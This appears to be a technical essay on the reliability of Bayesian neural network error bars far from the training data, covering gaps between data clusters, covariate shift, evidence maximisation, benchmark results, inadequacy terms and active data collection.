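The additional variance is almost zero near the origin, at 0.0003 for x = 0.1. If the modeller first centres and scales the inputs so that the training data lie close to the origin, they can therefore add the extra units to a finished network without retraining it or changing its mean output. But the training data then provide almost no information about ρ, because the evidence is nearly the same whatever its value. The modeller therefore has to assume how quickly the confidence falls with distance.

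## Whether the error bars can be trusted away from the training data

There is a good argument for trusting Bayesian error bars even far from the data. If the true curve is a random draw from the model's prior, and the noise is of the kind the model assumes, then given the data, the true value at any input is a random draw from the posterior. If the posterior is Gaussian, the true value lies within one error bar of the prediction 68% of the time. This holds at any distance from the data, because inputs that the data barely constrain get wider error bars.

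In practice the argument needs four premises:

1. The true function is plausible under the prior.
2. The computed posterior is close to the exact one.
3. The constants α and β, learned in one region, also hold in another.
4. High evidence on the training data is a reason to believe the model's predictions elsewhere.

MacKay warned that the truth can lie well outside a poor model's error bars. Collecting more data at the same inputs can make this worse. The earlier line fitted to ten readings of sin x at 0.63 and −0.63 missed the true value at x = 10 by nearly ten error bars. With 1,000 readings at those two inputs, the prediction becomes 9.3 ± 0.1, and the true value of −0.5 is 98 error bars away.

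### Gaps between groups of data

MacKay's robot arm training set has a gap of about 0.9 radians in the first joint angle. His network's error bars grew strongly at the edge of the data but only slightly in the gap. Slight growth is reasonable on this problem. The hand's coordinates are sums of sines and cosines, and the gap covers about a seventh of a period, so smooth curves that fit the data on both sides can differ only a little in between.

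The result depended on using the full Hessian. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that MacKay had noticed that a Gaussian without correlations between the weights did not give larger error bars away from the data, but he did not explain why in detail.

A small network shows why. Suppose three ReLU units have kinks at −1, 0 and 1, with output weights h, −2h and h. Their weighted sum is a tent: zero up to x = −1, rising to h at 0, and back to zero from x = 1. If h has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the curve is uncertain inside the gap and certain outside it. The uncertainty cancels to the right of the gap only because the three weights vary together. The table compares these error bars with those from three independent weights with the same standard deviations.

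| Input x | Error bar, weights varying together | Error bar, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.1 |

Without correlations, any uncertainty inside the gap also appears at the data on the right, so an approximation can fit those data only by removing the uncertainty everywhere.

Foong and colleagues proved a limit on the error bars of networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs when the posterior is approximated by independent Gaussians over the weights. If two points lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, then the variance at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both is at most the sum of their variances. For example, if the error bars are 0.1 at both points, the error bar at the origin cannot exceed about 0.14, however wide the gap. They proved a similar result for Monte Carlo dropout, which deletes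 hidden units at random when making predictions and treats the spread of the results as uncertainty. With dropout, the error bar between two points cannot exceed the larger of the error bars at those points. Both limits come from the form of the approximation, so a better prior or optimiser does not remove them. Accurate sampling from the posterior of the same kind of network gave markedly larger error bars in the gap.

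The theorems do not extend to deeper networks, because with two hidden layers, independent weights can reproduce any continuous mean and variance. But when Foong and colleagues trained networks of several depths, the error bars between two clusters of data were often about ten times too narrow. Even when training started from a distribution with suitable error bars in the gap, maximising the variational bound removed them.

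*Liberty or Depth* (2020) is more favourable to independent weights. It argues that the bound can be very loose when there are many inputs, and reports that deeper networks do show uncertainty between clusters, though less than accurate sampling gives. One difference between the experiments that may matter is that *Liberty or Depth* tuned the balance between the prior and the data, whereas Foong and colleagues kept the ordinary posterior. Both sides agree that the approximation loses some of the uncertainty.

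MacKay's own method, the Laplace method with linearised outputs, does well in gaps in the training data. Foong, Li and colleagues compared it with other methods on real regression problems in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). For each input variable, they sorted the data by it, trained on the outer two thirds, and tested on the middle third. On the energy and naval problems, a single fitted network scored dozens or hundreds of nats worse than the Laplace method, and the variational method without correlations did about as badly as the single network. Only the Laplace method both did well on ordinary random splits and avoided failing catastrophically on the gaps.

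The networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 units each, so the full Gauss-Newton matrix was small enough to invert. Foong and colleagues used tanh units because ReLUs caused problems with the linearisation. Larger networks need the approximate Hessians described earlier, which discard some of the correlations that made the method work here.

### When accurate averaging does worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that better computation does not always give more trustworthy extrapolation. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method Neal applied to the robot arm under its older name, hybrid Monte Carlo. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a residual network averaged over the posterior was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single fitted network. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it was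 25 points less accurate, at 44% against 69%.

The same thing happened in other tests. A convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate with averaging than without. On foggy or brightened digits, one averaged version did no better than guessing. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights, stayed above 90% accuracy.

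Izmailov and colleagues trace much of the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST, the pixels near the border are zero in every training image, so the weights attached to them do not affect the fit and their posterior is the same as their prior. Training a single network with weight decay sets these weights to zero, but sampling from the posterior gives them random values. If noise later makes the border pixels nonzero, the random weights pass that noise into the rest of the network.

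Averaging over the posterior does not cancel the noise from uncertain weights, because the network is nonlinear. Suppose the ordinary pixels give a ReLU unit an input of exactly 0, and the weight on a border pixel has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The single fitted network sets this weight to its mean, so the unit outputs 0 whatever the border pixel's value. Averaged over the posterior, the unit's output is 0.40 when the pixel is 1 and 4.0 when the pixel is 10.

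The same problem arises beyond border pixels whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, because the data then don't determine the first-layer weights along that direction. Any change to the inputs that breaks the pattern can disturb the predictions. This explains why noise did much more damage than rotating or shifting the images, which mostly preserves the relations between neighbouring pixels.

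The failure comes from the prior, which gives border pixels the same chance of mattering as central ones, although central pixels are clearly more likely to matter in images of digits. Izmailov and colleagues made the first layer's prior variance in each direction proportional to the variance of the training inputs in that direction, plus a small constant. With this prior, the averaged networks were competitive with deep ensembles, but they still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast.

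MacKay's linearised method largely avoids this kind of damage. When the output is linear in the parameters, an undetermined weight with mean zero widens the error bar but leaves the mean prediction unchanged. The linearised Laplace method treats a network's output as linear in its parameters, so its mean prediction always matches the fitted network's. In two-class problems, moderation never changes which class is more likely, so accuracy under shift cannot fall below the single network's. The width of the error bars still depends on the prior.

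### Constants learned in another region

Along a direction that the data do not determine, the posterior standard deviation of the weights is 1/√α. MacKay's rule sets α using the weights that the data do determine. Error bars far from the data are therefore reliable only if the undetermined weights are about as large as the determined ones. If they are ten times larger, the corresponding error bars are ten times too narrow. One cannot detect this from the training data, because the undetermined weights hardly affect the fit. Giving each group of weights its own α helps only if the undetermined weights share a group with determined weights of similar size.

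The noise constant β has the same limitation. If a sensor's noise rises from a standard deviation of 0.2 in the training region to 1 outside it, the error bars on new readings there are about five times too narrow, even if the fitted curve is right.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, replace the fixed prior with one that depends on both the training inputs and the new inputs, and that becomes more uncertain as the two move apart. They learn how uncertain it should be by drawing many small random samples from the training data, each somewhat different from the whole, and treating them as examples of possible shifts. They report much better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. But the simulated shifts contain only training inputs, so the method still has to extrapolate to kinds of input that are missing from the training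 set.

### Equal evidence, different predictions

The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training data, so two models that make identical predictions throughout the training region have the same evidence, whatever they predict outside it.

Two models can have equal evidence on the ten readings of sin x at ±0.63 and still make different predictions far from them. One model is the straight line wx. The other has the same prior on w and follows the same line between −2 and 2, but is flat beyond. Their evidence is equal for any readings taken between −2 and 2, so more readings there would not change the odds between them. At x = 10, the first predicts 9.2 ± 1.0 and the second predicts 1.8 ± 0.2. The true value is −0.5, roughly ten or more error bars from each prediction.

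The evidence tests extrapolation within the range of the data, since it includes predictions of points near the edge from points in the middle. This is an advantage over the fit alone, and it counts against a model that fails as soon as it leaves the first few points. But it can't show that a model that succeeds there will also succeed beyond the data. That assumption needs other support, such as a physical theory. For example, timing a ball over the first metre of its fall supports a quadratic law for its height, but those timings can't settle when air resistance might become important in a longer fall.

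Maximising the evidence can also make extrapolation worse. Lotfi and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes, one with a constant mean and one with a small neural network as its mean function. They chose the network's weights by maximising the evidence. The network overfitted the training points, and the model made poor, overconfident predictions outside the training region.

The Occam factor does not penalise the network's weights, because the researcher maximises over them instead of integrating. The weights still affect the error bars through the residuals, which are the gaps between the readings and the mean. If the researcher sets the overall scale of the process and its noise by maximising the evidence, the best scale is proportional to the typical size of the residuals. A network that makes every residual 20 times smaller therefore makes every error bar 20 times narrower. Error bars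 far from the data, where a Gaussian process returns to its prior width, narrow by the same factor even though the researcher has learned nothing there.

Lotfi and colleagues note that Iwata and Ghahramani, who proposed a similar model in 2017, expected its Bayesian treatment to reduce overfitting. Averaging over the network's weights as well would restore the penalty, but the extrapolation would then depend on the prior over the weights.

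### Measurements under distribution shift

The largest early test of these issues was *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a benchmark by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google (2019). They trained classifiers on images, text and records of advertising clicks, then measured how accuracy and confidence changed as the test data moved away from the training data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, at five strengths each, and replaced a growing fraction of the categorical inputs in the advertising data with random values.

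Calibration got worse with increasing shift for every method, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts but fell behind as the shifts grew. On the advertising data, it did worse under shift than no adjustment. Deep ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. The exception was MNIST, where a variational method had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but the best probabilities under strong shift.

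The benchmark did not include MacKay's Laplace method, but it did include two methods that treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. One uses a variational Gaussian without correlations, and the other uses dropout. Both did worse than an ordinary network on distorted images. Kristiadi and colleagues' Gaussian last layer did better far from the training data, but they had tuned the Gaussian's width partly on noise images.

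More recent work uses different methods but finds a broadly similar pattern. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares methods on seven engineering data sets, with no shift between training and test data, a mild shift, and a severe one. It measures coverage, the fraction of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. Several of the methods are conformal, meaning they set interval widths from errors on held-out data and guarantee the intended coverage if new data come from the same source.

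With no shift, the conformal methods reached at least 94.6% coverage on every data set, and the neural Bayesian methods came close without a guarantee. A Gaussian process averaged 93% but fell to 86% on one data set. Coverage declined under the mild shift and collapsed under the severe one, where no method that had to make a prediction for every input kept its intended coverage. Unlike the Bayesian argument, the conformal guarantee does not require the true function to be plausible under a prior. But it requires new data to resemble the old, so it does not hold under these shifts.

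For language models, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares the Laplace approximation with a new method that learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on one set of science questions, the Laplace version was best calibrated on questions from that set and two similar ones. On four university and professional subjects far from the training material, the new method was better calibrated in three: computer science, law and health. Its confidence in those three was still off by an average of 11 to 17 percentage points. The results suggest that the Laplace approximation, which adds uncertainty after ordinary training, works best on data close to the training set.

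Uncertainty tends to rise with distance from the training data, which gives some support for using it as a warning. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) trained Bayesian networks on time series from three sources and applied them to eight domains. Uncertainty generally rose with a domain's statistical distance from the source data, but some domains got lower uncertainty than closer ones. The rate of increase also varied between networks, and one network's uncertainty levelled off sooner than the others'. A threshold that separates familiar from unfamiliar data for one network may therefore fail for another.

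*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of automatic sleep scoring, says it is unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability under shift. One reason it gives is a 2025 finding that adding a local posterior around each member of a deep ensemble can improve performance on unfamiliar data while reducing it on familiar data. The evidence since 2019 suggests that averaging over several solutions often helps but sometimes hurts, and that no method keeps its error bars accurate under a large enough shift.

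### Modelling what is missing

A researcher who suspects that the model cannot represent the true function can add a term for the difference. Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* for neural operators, which are networks that replace slow physical simulations. A neural operator learns to map a simulation's inputs, such as how easily heat flows at each point of a material, to the solution of the governing equations.

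They first fitted a Laplace posterior without the extra term to two types of network and increased the number of training simulations to 8,192. The average relative error levelled off at about 9.5% for one type and 6.5% for the other, while the predicted uncertainty kept shrinking. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so a missing hypothesis can make error bars too narrow even without a distribution shift.

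As a remedy, Singh and colleagues wrote the true solution as the network's prediction plus an inadequacy term plus noise. Training data alone can't separate the first two, because a change in the weights and a change in the inadequacy may explain the same data equally well. They therefore also used the governing equation. They inserted the network's prediction into the equation, measured the resulting error, and calculated the correction that would remove this error if the equation were linear near the prediction.

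For example, the equation u³ + u = 2 has the solution 1. If the network predicts 0.9, the left side is 1.629, which is 0.371 too small. The slope of the left side at 0.9 is 3.43, so the correction is 0.371/3.43, or 0.108, and the corrected value is 1.008. The correction reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.008 without solving the equation.

In the full procedure, Singh and colleagues trained a preliminary network on half of the simulations and calculated corrections like this one at new inputs. They fitted a Gaussian process to the corrections to estimate the inadequacy and its uncertainty at any input. They then trained the final network on the other half of the simulations, adding the estimated inadequacy to its predictions and the uncertainty of that estimate to the noise.

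The average error was about 1% with 512 simulations and 512 corrections, and about 0.3% with 4,096 of each. The error bars were wider than those of the plain network. In a model of brain tumour growth, 50 tumour outlines sampled from the plain network's posterior lay close together around the wrong boundary. The outlines from the new method were more spread out and closer to the simulated tumour.

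The forward tests used inputs from the training distribution, so they do not show that the method extrapolates. It does have one advantage far from the training data, because a researcher can check the governing equation at any input. But the correction is reliable only if the prediction is already fairly close. In the example, where the true value is 1, a network that predicted 0 would get a correction of 2, so its prediction would go from 1 too low to 1 too high. The method also needs a trustworthy governing equation, which a researcher predicting house prices or diagnosing patients from images does not have. A general-purpose inadequacy term fitted to the training data alone would have no more information about distant inputs than the original model.

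### What a user can do

One useful check is to fit several models with similar evidence and compare their predictions at the inputs of interest. If the predictions differ by much more than their error bars, those error bars are too narrow. The straight line and the line that flattens out give 9.2 ± 1.0 and 1.8 ± 0.2 at x = 10. Averaging them with equal weight, as MacKay's ideal Bayesian prediction would, gives 5.5 ± 3.7, and the true value of −0.5 is then 1.6 error bars away. Most of the wider error bar comes from the disagreement between the models. Agreement is less conclusive than disagreement, because models from the same family often share the same fault. The check is therefore most informative with models that behave differently far from the data, such as a Gaussian process, a tanh network and a spline.

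The check on held-out data should resemble the intended use. Random test points lie among the training points, so they test only interpolation over short distances. One can test interpolation across a gap by holding out the middle third along each input, as Foong and colleagues did, and extrapolation by holding out an end of the range, the most recent months, or all the data from one hospital. One then counts how many held-out readings fall within one and two error bars. A bad result shows that the error bars are unreliable under that kind of shift, but a good result is reassuring only about shifts of a similar kind and size.

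The most direct remedy is to collect data where the uncertainty is high. MacKay's criterion is to take the measurement that gives the most information about the parameters, which is at the input with the widest error bar. This choice is reliable only if the error bars are, as the earlier example of a single bump showed.

Foong and colleagues measured how much poor error bars reduce accuracy when they are used to choose training data. They used the naval data set, which has 14 inputs and 11,934 data points. Starting from 5 random points, they added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the point with the largest predicted variance, and compared the result with adding 50 points chosen at random. The table shows the root mean square error on test data, averaged over 20 runs. The data are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

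| Method | Hidden layers | Random points | Points chosen by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (infinitely wide network) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Variational, independent weights | 1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian process (infinitely wide network) | 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Variational, independent weights | 4 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

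With exact inference, choosing points by uncertainty cut the error to about a third of what random choice gave, but with the one-layer approximations it did much worse than random choice. The data form clusters at different distances from the origin, and the variational method never sampled the nearest ones because its error bars were too narrow there. The Gaussian process sampled every cluster.

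Another of MacKay's criteria depends less on a single model. Under this criterion, the researcher measures at the input that would best distinguish two rival models, which tends to be where their predictions differ by much more than their error bars. For the straight line and the line that flattens out, readings between −2 and 2 would not help, but one reading at x = 10 would normally be enough to choose between them. If that reading were near −0.5, it would be very improbable under both models, which would be a reason to look for a third. The criterion fails only where all the rival models agree and are wrong. A researcher can guard against that by taking some measurements across the whole region of interest, whatever the error bars there.
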